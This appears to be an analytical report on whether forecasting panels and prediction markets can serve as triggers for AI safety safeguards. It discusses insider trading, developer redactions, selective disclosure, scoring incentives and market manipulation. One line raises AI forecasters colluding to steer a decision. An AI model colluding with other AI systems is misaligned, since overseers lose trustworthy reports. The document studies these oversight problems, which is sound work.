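OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to a WIRED report summarised in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Gizmodo also mentions 77 suspicious positions held in 60 digital wallets. The timing of these positions suggests that others may also have used confidential information, though it does not prove a breach.

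The best-documented case involves Google, although the information was not about AI models. On May 27, 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over bets on Polymarket. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million between October and December 2025. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls this the first such case against an employee of a public company. No court has yet tested the allegations.

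The bets concerned Google's annual list of top searches. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, the engineer allegedly checked the confidential data on November 27 and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar as the most searched person. About three hours later, he bet on d4vd at a price close to zero. So traders thought the result was almost impossible a week before Google published the list, even though it already appeared in Google's internal data. A public market could be just as wrong about a dangerous test result that only a few employees of an AI company had seen.

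Users of Discord and X had publicly speculated that the account belonged to a Google insider, and their suspicions informed the government's investigation. Securities Docket's *SDNY, CFTC Charge Google Employee With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Polymarket said its own systems had flagged the trader. The CFTC has brought a parallel civil suit seeking repayment, penalties and a permanent trading ban.

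Enforcement has since widened. Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). The Securities and Exchange Commission is also watching prediction markets for insider trading and fraud (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*), and contracts on corporate earnings have raised questions about which agency is responsible. If an AI company is publicly traded, the same test result could affect both its share price and a contract on its next model.

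A developer could try to make such trading lawful by permitting staff to bet on a few named safety contracts. Staff owe the duty to the company, so its consent might remove the breach, though exchange rules and securities law could still prohibit the trading. The bets would also indirectly reveal the company's test results to competitors and investors, who could watch the same price. If the company is willing to reveal that much, it could give the results to a panel or a regulator, who would then have the evidence as well as the price.

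## What outside forecasters are allowed to see

A market price can reveal a developer's secrets only if someone who knows them trades, often in breach of a duty to the company. The developer could instead show outsiders its data, but it would then choose what they see.

Developers hold at least five kinds of private information that could change a forecast used as a safeguard trigger:

| What the developer knows | Forecast it would change |
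|---|---|
| What its unreleased models can do | Whether a crossing has already happened |
| Results of internal tests | How close a model is to a threshold, and how much uplift it gives |
| Training plans, including dates and computing power | When the next crossing will come |
| How much of its research AI does | Whether the AI-research threshold is met, and how soon other crossings will follow |
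| Reports of misuse | How many people attempt attacks, and so the expected harm |

Public models alone can give the wrong idea of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's released models could be read as showing a steady pace of improvement with one jump, at Mythos. That reading doesn't fit the data once the scores of its unreleased models are included.

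Misuse reports can change a forecast even if no model improves. If a panel assumed 200 attempts a year and a developer's records show 400, the expected harm doubles.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at such information is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published it on November 5, 2026, five days before the company announced that it had met its threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

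Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

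The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A trigger set at a doubled rate would not fire on the central benchmark estimate, but it might fire on METR's overall judgement, which also drew on non-public evidence.

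METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why those polls are compatible with only a doubling in the pace of progress, though a panel that saw nothing else might think that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Training compute and better algorithms both contribute to progress, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate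 of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the figure to around 10.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

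Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. The redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, they also removed METR's reasons for believing that AI was behind most of the current speed-up. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's finding about the cause of the speed-up, which is also part of Anthropic's threshold.

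Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether the company has met a threshold. The company's concern is serious because a public account of how to speed up AI research could lead models to reach thresholds sooner, and safeguards are meant to be in place before they do. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

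Other redactions matter less. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. It judged that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

### What one public record allows

On November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model (one not yet trained further for particular uses) predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would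 suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the one before.

In an invented example, loss falls by 0.04 over four years, or 0.01 a year, and then by 0.035 in six months, or 0.07 a year, which is seven times the old rate. Anyone with the published series can make such a comparison, dispute the starting date and try another. They cannot do this with the redacted parts of the Anthropic assessment, although METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment.

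Faster falls in loss, however, could come from more computing power, better algorithms, better data or AI doing the research, and the loss record alone cannot separate these causes. It also gives no direct information about whether a model can help a novice make a virus. The factor of seven is not comparable with METR's factor of two for Anthropic, because the first describes prediction errors and the second describes benchmark results. OpenAI published the record by choice, so a panel that based a trigger on it would need the company to promise to keep publishing the same measure, even when the results were unwelcome.

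### Who may publish and who may redact

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests can show what one model can do, but not when the company will train the next one or how much of its research is done by AI. To answer those questions, outsiders need access to the company's records and staff.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. The six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent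 evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope. A panel such as LEAP, by contrast, works from public information and needs no company's permission:

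| | Who publishes | Who can redact or delay | Asked for probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Apparently not |
| Panel using public information | The organiser | No developer | Yes |

METR's assessment included a range of plausible rates but no probability that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, and METR published no forecasts for future models. A forecast trigger needs such probabilities, but the panels that produce them lack the information available to assessors like METR. One remedy would be to ask embedded assessors to include a few probabilities in each report, such as the chance that any internal model will cross a named threshold within six months.

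When a forecast serves as a safeguard trigger, delaying its publication could do more harm than redacting it. A panel that publishes "30% within six months" without its reasons still gives the developer time to prepare, but publishing the same forecast four months late leaves only two months.

Some earlier arrangements gave companies more control. METR based its first Frontier Risk Report on tests of unreleased models and on confidential evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence to release, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

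Critics doubt that METR can be a real check on AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

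These disclosures don't show that METR's conclusions were wrong, and the conclusions were not especially convenient for Anthropic. But the company has compared its arrangement to bank supervision, and a bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. If a developer's obligations depended on an assessor's forecast, the developer would have a stronger reason to end the assessor's access just before the forecast rose.

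### Misleading a panel with true statements

A developer can influence a forecast through its choice of words without lying. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

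The public statement fairly summarized a central estimate below two, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A panel that read only the public version could reasonably have given a low probability that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

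METR had also criticised the previous report, from February, which relied on internal evaluations, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) noted that the public could not examine any of this evidence and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the survey's small sample and framing made it weak evidence about the level of risk.

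Selective disclosure can distort a forecast much more than wording does. In the following invented example, a panel initially gives a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and the developer must add safeguards if the panel's figure is 10% or more. Each test of the model gives either a reassuring or an alarming result:

| | Reassuring result | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Model has crossed the threshold | 40% | 60% |
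| Model has not crossed it | 90% | 10% |

The developer runs five tests with independent errors. Two results are reassuring and three are alarming, and the developer shares only the reassuring ones. The panel starts with odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies these odds by 0.4/0.9 for each reassuring result. If it assumes that the developer ran only two tests, the new odds are 0.25 × (0.4/0.9)² = 0.049, or a probability of 4.7%, and the developer doesn't have to add safeguards.

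If the panel saw all five results, it would also multiply the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6 for each of the three alarming ones. The odds would become 0.049 × 6³, or about 10.7, a probability of 91%.

A suspicious panel can partly protect itself. Suppose it knows that the developer shares every reassuring result and hides every alarming one, and thinks it equally likely that the developer ran two tests or five. It then has to ask how often a developer would end up with exactly two reassuring results:

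| | Two tests | Five tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has crossed the threshold | 16% | 34.6% | 25.3% |
| Model has not crossed it | 81% | 0.8% | 40.9% |

The panel multiplies its initial odds by 25.3/40.9, which gives a probability of 13.4%. This is enough to fire the trigger but far below 91%. If the panel also knew that the developer had run five tests, it could infer that the other three results were alarming and reach 91% without seeing them. Knowing how many tests a developer has run can therefore be as valuable as seeing the results.

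A developer can subtly distort the evidence that outside forecasters see. It can stop testing after a good result, test a model with weaker prompts, or report only the one benchmark on which progress was slow. The distortion can also go the other way, because a company that is selling shares may prefer to publish evidence of rapid progress.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a small panel whose members have security clearance, or at least sign confidentiality agreements, and can see everything relevant. Each additional person with access increases the risk that information is leaked or stolen. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but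 it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A cleared panel would also have to be much smaller than LEAP's 399 experts and superforecasters. Few people understand both AI and virology, and background checks would reduce that number further.

A fixed disclosure list would make selective disclosure harder. Before testing starts, the developer and the panel would agree which tests the developer will run, how it will run them and which results it will share. The panel would notice if the developer left an item blank. Anthropic's decision to drop the check of its computing power, for example, would have counted as a refusal that the panel could take into account. METR has tried something similar with an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements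 weren't misleading.

The list would have to specify the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, as well as the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A list can also become outdated. If it names a benchmark on which every new model scores near the maximum, a developer can disclose everything required and still give forecasters almost no useful information.

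A cleared panel could also publish its probabilities but keep its reasons confidential. The public would then see the numbers the trigger depends on, and competitors would learn little about how the developer trains its models. However, a jump from 5% to 40% after a visit to one company would still suggest to competitors that the company has made a breakthrough.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on judgements whose evidence stays hidden. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Other companies also can't learn from the evidence, and independent scientists, who gain less than company employees do from moving fast, can't help to set standards. Scoring would answer part of this objection. If a panel kept its reasons sealed but made forty forecasts a year about benchmark results,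 anyone could calculate its Brier score. The score would not show whether the panel was right about a 1% risk of catastrophe, so the reasons would matter most for forecasts of that kind. An organiser could unseal those reasons after a year or two, once they had lost most of their commercial value.

Laws could require developers to grant access, so that they could no longer withdraw it. Laws could also punish a company that withheld an item on the list, and pay for assessors with public money. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. A subpoena would help with one report, but a trigger requires regular access under fixed rules. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose, by December 15, 2026, ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. One drawback of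 a legal duty is that officials would also hold the secrets, and a government that wants its own companies to win may not handle safety information impartially.

### Whether inside information improves forecasts

Inside information has changed forecasts of AI progress, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it makes them more accurate. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large in November 2026 at less than 4%. They called METR's report the biggest single reason for their new forecasts, which put fully automated AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people also revised their expectations, although many sceptics remained. It is too early to know whether the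 new forecasts are better than the old ones.

Some of the information was available without special access. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecasts, because people inside the companies had long been saying in public that progress was fast and getting faster. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. This fits the good record of company leaders in Todd's comparison. But leaders may have done well because they were optimistic at a time when AI moved fast, so we can't tell from their record how much their knowledge helped.

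Inside data can also be hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Access might therefore help most with questions about the present, such as whether an unreleased model has already passed a test, and less with predicting whether a model will cross a threshold two years from now.

A developer could run a fairly inexpensive experiment to test whether internal data improves forecasts. It would give the data to a random half of a panel, ask both halves to forecast twenty benchmark results due within six months, and compare their Brier scores. The informed half would have to keep the data secret from the other half and from competitors. An outsider would also have to choose the data, or the experiment would measure only the value of what the developer was willing to show.

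## Manipulation when a forecast has consequences

Forecasters in a tournament have little reason to report anything except what they believe. But when a forecast can require a developer to delay a product, some people benefit from a higher forecast and others from a lower one, and a few of them may be on the panel.

### What a dishonest forecast costs

The Brier score favours honesty, but it makes small lies almost free. A panellist who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a score of

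*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

She can't avoid the first term on the right, which reflects her uncertainty about the event. The second is the penalty for misreporting. If she believes 8% and the trigger is set at 10%, reporting 10% adds (0.10 − 0.08)² = 0.0004 points to the 0.0736 she would expect to lose anyway. If the organisers pay $1,000 per point, misreporting costs her 40 cents.

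Someone who thinks the safeguards might prevent thousands of deaths will gladly accept a loss of 0.0004 points. A panellist who believes 11% but owns shares in the developer may accept the same loss to report 9%, and both can tell themselves that they are only rounding.

The penalty grows with the square of the gap between a forecaster's report and her true belief, so even a slight interest in the result can make a sizeable lie worthwhile. Suppose one panellist's report decides whether the safeguards apply, and she values them at 0.001 points, or one dollar. She then gains by reporting 10% whenever her true belief is above about 6.8%.

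A gradual response weakens this incentive. If the developer phases in safeguards as the forecast rises from 5% to 15%, each percentage point brings a tenth of the benefit, and the forecaster's best exaggeration shrinks to half a percentage point. But some obligations can't be phased in, because a company either releases a model or doesn't. A gradual rule also gives every forecaster whose belief falls within the range a reason to exaggerate slightly, including those whose beliefs are far from any single threshold.

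A larger panel increases the scoring penalty one person would face for lying to move the mean. If all 20 members believe 8%, one of them would have to report 48% to raise the mean to 10%. That member would expect to lose 0.16 points, 400 times as much as a lone forecaster who reported 10% instead of 8%. A median protects even better against a single extreme answer, but less well against small lies by several people. If 8 of 21 members honestly report 10% or more, three others who believe 8% can raise the median to 10% by reporting 10%, and each would expect to lose only 0.0004 points. Members who share an employer or a worry could do this without coordinating.

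### Alarms that prevent their own confirmation

Suppose a panel correctly puts the chance of an attack at 15% without safeguards, and safeguards would reduce it to 3%. The trigger fires, the developer adds the safeguards, and most likely no attack happens. The 15% forecast then has a squared error of 0.0225, compared with 0.0009 for a forecast of 3%. After a few such years, the panel looks alarmist, and the developer can cite its record as a reason to ignore it.

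Scoring can also give a panellist who cares only about her score a reason to trigger safeguards. The penalty of 0.0004 applies only if her report doesn't change the probability of the event. Suppose her report determines whether the developer adds safeguards, and she believes the chance of an attack is 8% without them and 1% with them. If she honestly reports 8%, the developer does nothing and her expected score is 0.0736. If she reports 10%, the developer adds safeguards and her expected score improves to 0.018, because the outcome is easier to predict.

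The organisers could instead ask a conditional question and cancel it if the company adds the safeguards. That removes the reward for making the outcome predictable, but no forecast above the trigger is then scored. A panel could report 60% without risking a penalty, and its public record would cover only its forecasts below the trigger.

The best defence is to score forecasts of something that people will measure whether or not the trigger fires. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops the idea of scoring forecasters on observable proxies. A panel could forecast whether novices using a new model will pass a laboratory test, with the model's safeguards switched off as in the Active Site trial. An outside group would then run the test regardless of the forecast. Safeguards on the public product wouldn't affect the result, so a forecast that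 fired the trigger could still prove correct. The step from a test result to actual harm would remain unscored, and much of the uncertainty about biological risk is in that step.

### What decision-market theory proves

In a decision market, an organiser collects a forecast for each option and uses the forecasts to choose one. A trigger that relies on conditional forecasts works the same way, even if the forecasts come from a panel. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain the difficulty in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked, so an expert's earnings may depend on which option the organiser chooses.

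In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that even a forecaster with no stake in a decision can have a reason to misreport when the forecast influences it. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they showed that no scoring rule that treats all options alike can guarantee honest forecasts if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a related result, that a neutral and fully informed trader may gain by getting a worse option chosen.

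An invented example shows how. A regulator will adopt whichever of two safeguard packages has the lower forecast risk of a serious incident, and one trader knows the true risks:

| | True risk | Market forecast before she trades |
|---|---|---|
| Package A | 2% | 2% |
| Package B | 5% | 15% |

An informed trader earns points for improving the forecast's expected Brier score, but only for the package that the regulator adopts. If she honestly corrects B from 15% to 5% and leaves A at 2%, the regulator adopts A, and she earns nothing because A's forecast was already right. If she also raises A to 6%, the regulator adopts B and cancels all bets on A. She then expects to earn (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.01 points, even though B has two and a half times the risk of A. Another informed trader could undo this, but only before the market closes.

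*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a theorem by Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder that a decision market makes honest reporting strictly the best strategy if and only if the decision is partly random and every option has some chance of being chosen. In the example, the regulator could adopt the better-looking package with 99% probability and the other with 1%, then divide each score by the probability of adopting the package it chose. The trader would then expect 0.01 points for correcting B, whatever she said about A. Lying about A would lower her expected score by (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016 points, so she would do best to tell the truth.

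When the risk is catastrophic, releasing a model without safeguards at random can do serious expected harm, even if it is done rarely. Suppose the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 1.5% if a company releases a model without safeguards and 0.3% if it adds them. A 1% chance of withholding the safeguards at random adds 0.012 percentage points of risk, or 12 expected deaths per decision. Some regulators might accept that in exchange for better forecasts, but few could defend it if a random release led to an epidemic.

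Forecasters also have to trust that the rule gives every option a chance, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets*. If they expect officials to overrule the draw when it picks a dangerous option, they have the same reason to lie as before. Making such a draw less likely reduces the danger but increases the payments. If the chance is one in 10,000, the organiser would have to raise a $100 reward to $1 million.

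Two other designs avoid the random draw. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, at least two forecasters compete so that one's gain is the other's loss, and the decision maker acts on the most favourable forecast. In equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the best option, provided the forecasters don't collude, which is a particular concern if they are AI systems. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. Nobody knows which option the combined reports will select, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the random draw. Private estimates on a panel can work similarly, but not when everybody can guess the result, for example because the model is plainly dangerous.

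In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder also consider asking a single expert to recommend an action. The organiser must then find an expert whose interests match its own, or use payments to align them.

The theory shows that people can gain by lying, not that they will.

### Attempts to move market prices

Economists have long argued that markets resist manipulation, because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives others a chance to profit by pushing it back. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which a manipulator can even make prices more accurate on average, because others have a reason to become informed when they can trade against one. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested resistance to manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006. According to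 the summary in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) later presented laboratory evidence against the view that markets resist manipulation.

Evidence from real markets begins with Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*. They collected 3,701 odds from New York's betting markets on races for president, governor and mayor between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers often accused them of trying to make a candidate look stronger. They also studied sudden sales on the site TradeSports in 2004, and made random trades of their own on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction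 markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on the site Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets to a push up, a push down or no push:

| Market | Push | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1880–1944 | 19 alleged manipulations | Odds mostly near their old level within days |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | Price of a Bush win cut from 54 to 10 in minutes, for about $20,000 | Old level within an hour |
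| Iowa, 2000 | 11 trades, $3,116 in total | Half the effect after two hours, none after twelve |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | 5 points up or down | Gap of 10 points between the two groups still 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days |

Short attacks can still matter. A trigger tied to the latest TradeSports trade would have fired within minutes. The attack also received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

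The Manifold pushes probably lasted longer because they were small enough to look plausible and because few people were watching. The average market had 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders and seemed to recover faster where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, although the second difference could be chance. Most Manifold users could give their winnings only to charity, so the researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. A trade of about $16 moved the average price by four points, and part of the effect remained six days later.

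A contract on AI-enabled catastrophe would probably resemble these markets more than a market on a presidential election. If manipulation raised its price from 7 cents to 12 and the increase faded at Manifold's average rate, the price would still be about 10.7 cents after a week. Averaging the price over a week would defeat an attack like the one on TradeSports, but it would not keep this contract below a 10-cent trigger.

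### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also manipulate the event the contract measures. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Dai and colleagues found that large Bitcoin orders then began to arrive on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each period, and that the resulting price changes partly reversed soon afterwards. A side that traders gave a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time when a suspicious burst of orders ran against it.

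Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even the rest of the time. Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits and could not observe their intentions, but the profits fell when the opportunity for manipulation shrank. In August, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which was soon calculated over the final 60 seconds. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

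A safeguard trigger tied to a single benchmark run would have a similar weakness, since a developer could hold back a strong result until after the deadline. The Bitcoin case suggests settling such contracts on several runs by an independent tester. The developer would still control when the tester first sees the model.

Other manipulators might spread false information. When fake election polls appeared in 2026, many people first suspected that somebody had planted them to profit from the price change, according to NPR's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). An invented leak about a dangerous model could have the same effect. It can also be hard to tell whether a large bet is manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's odds on Polymarket. The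 size of the bet doesn't show whether the trader wanted to move the price or expected Trump to win.

### The price of a delay

Moving a thin market costs far less than a developer could lose from a delayed release. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses 173.7 million trades to estimate how much money usually accompanies a five-point price change. The median was $21,773 across all contracts with a measurable effect and $8,144 in technology. The true cost is lower because the trader can later sell the position.

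The price change costs $8,144, about four seconds of revenue for Anthropic at the roughly $65 billion a year it was earning in September 2026. The cost of a delay depends on the model and its competitors, but if releasing a month late lost Anthropic 1% of one month's revenue, the loss would be about $54 million, more than 6,000 times the cost of the price change. A rival that wanted the delay could push the price up just as cheaply.

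Holding a price down for weeks would cost more, because informed traders would keep buying. If a contract is worth 15 cents and the developer keeps it at 9 cents by selling to every buyer, the developer loses an average of 6 cents per contract. The developer would lose $54 million only if other traders bought 900 million contracts for $81 million. Markets on major elections might attract that much money, but a market on one model's biological risk almost certainly wouldn't.

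Exchanges can limit how much each person trades, as the Iowa markets did with a cap of $500. But a cap also limits the informed traders who would correct a manipulated price, and a manipulator may be able to get around it by recruiting others to trade. US law requires listed contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which gives regulators a reason to reject thinly traded contracts. If they did, many of the contracts needed for safeguard triggers might never exist.

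Suspicion of manipulation can do damage even if nobody manipulates the market. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which managers who only suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies. A developer might therefore escape a trigger just by persuading the regulator that somebody had tampered with the price.

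### Who appoints and pays a panel

Whoever chooses a panel's members may be able to shift its forecast, even if every member reports honestly and there is no market price to manipulate. Suppose 40% of qualified experts would report a probability of at least 10%, and the trigger fires if the median of an 11-member panel reaches that level. If members are drawn at random, the trigger fires 25% of the time. If the developer quietly avoids worried experts, so that each seat has only a 30% chance of going to one, it fires 8% of the time. If a worried funder raises that chance to 50%, it fires 50% of the time. A larger panel would make the result depend less on luck, but it wouldn't correct the bias.

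The best defence is to draw panel members at random from a list that a neutral body compiles, and let the developer and its critics each reject a few names. The neutral body still has to decide who belongs on the list. If only 30 people understand both virology and AI, a few rejections could change the result.

The source of the panel's money matters for the same reason. A developer that pays a panel can decline to renew its contract, and so can a philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project and helped choose its concerned group. That was reasonable in a study of why two camps disagree, but a developer could easily challenge a binding trigger if a funder had helped choose the panel. A levy on all developers, paid to an independent body that appoints members for a single fixed term, would remove the fear of non-renewal, though the prospect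 of a future job or grant could still influence members.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field this small. More than a fifth of the experts in LEAP's first surveys worked for AI companies, and more than a quarter had ties to effective altruism, whose funders pay for much of the work on AI risk. These ties don't make a forecast dishonest, but the financial stakes can be much larger than the $2,000 a year that LEAP pays each expert. Someone with $1 million of company shares gains or loses $10,000, five times that amount, when the share price moves by 1%. Excluding both groups could remove up to about half of the experts, including many who know the most about unreleased models or the dangers of AI.

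Organisers could instead require members to disclose their interests and sell relevant shares, then calculate the result with and without those who still have a conflict. If the trigger fires either way, the conflicts didn't decide it. If the results differ, the organisers need a rule, fixed in advance, for which one to use, and choosing that rule is another opportunity for influence.

### Who words and resolves the questions

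Whoever writes a question can influence the trigger without influencing any forecaster. LEAP's question about release restrictions seems to have failed to cover the US order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by accident, but a developer's lawyers could create such a gap on purpose. Critics could instead define "serious incident" so broadly that one is almost certain to occur.

Before a question takes effect, organisers can ask two independent judges to apply its wording to a dozen past incidents. If the judges disagree about three of them, the wording needs revision. This test catches ambiguities that have already come up, but AI often produces events that nobody thought to include in the test.

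The judge who resolves the question has even more power, because the ruling determines both the outcome and every panellist's score. A panellist who expects a lenient judge has an incentive to forecast the ruling instead of the event. One remedy comes from commercial arbitration, where each side names an arbitrator and those two choose a third. The arbitrators would still depend on evidence that the developer holds and may disclose selectively.

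### Pressure from both sides

Parties other than the developer might also put pressure on a panel. The developer's investors want the product on sale, and a government may want its own companies to stay ahead. Pressure in the other direction could come from rivals that would gain from a delay, firms that sell safeguards or testing, and campaigners who think the danger is much greater than the panel does. A rich developer might even welcome an industry-wide trigger if its smaller competitors couldn't afford the costs.

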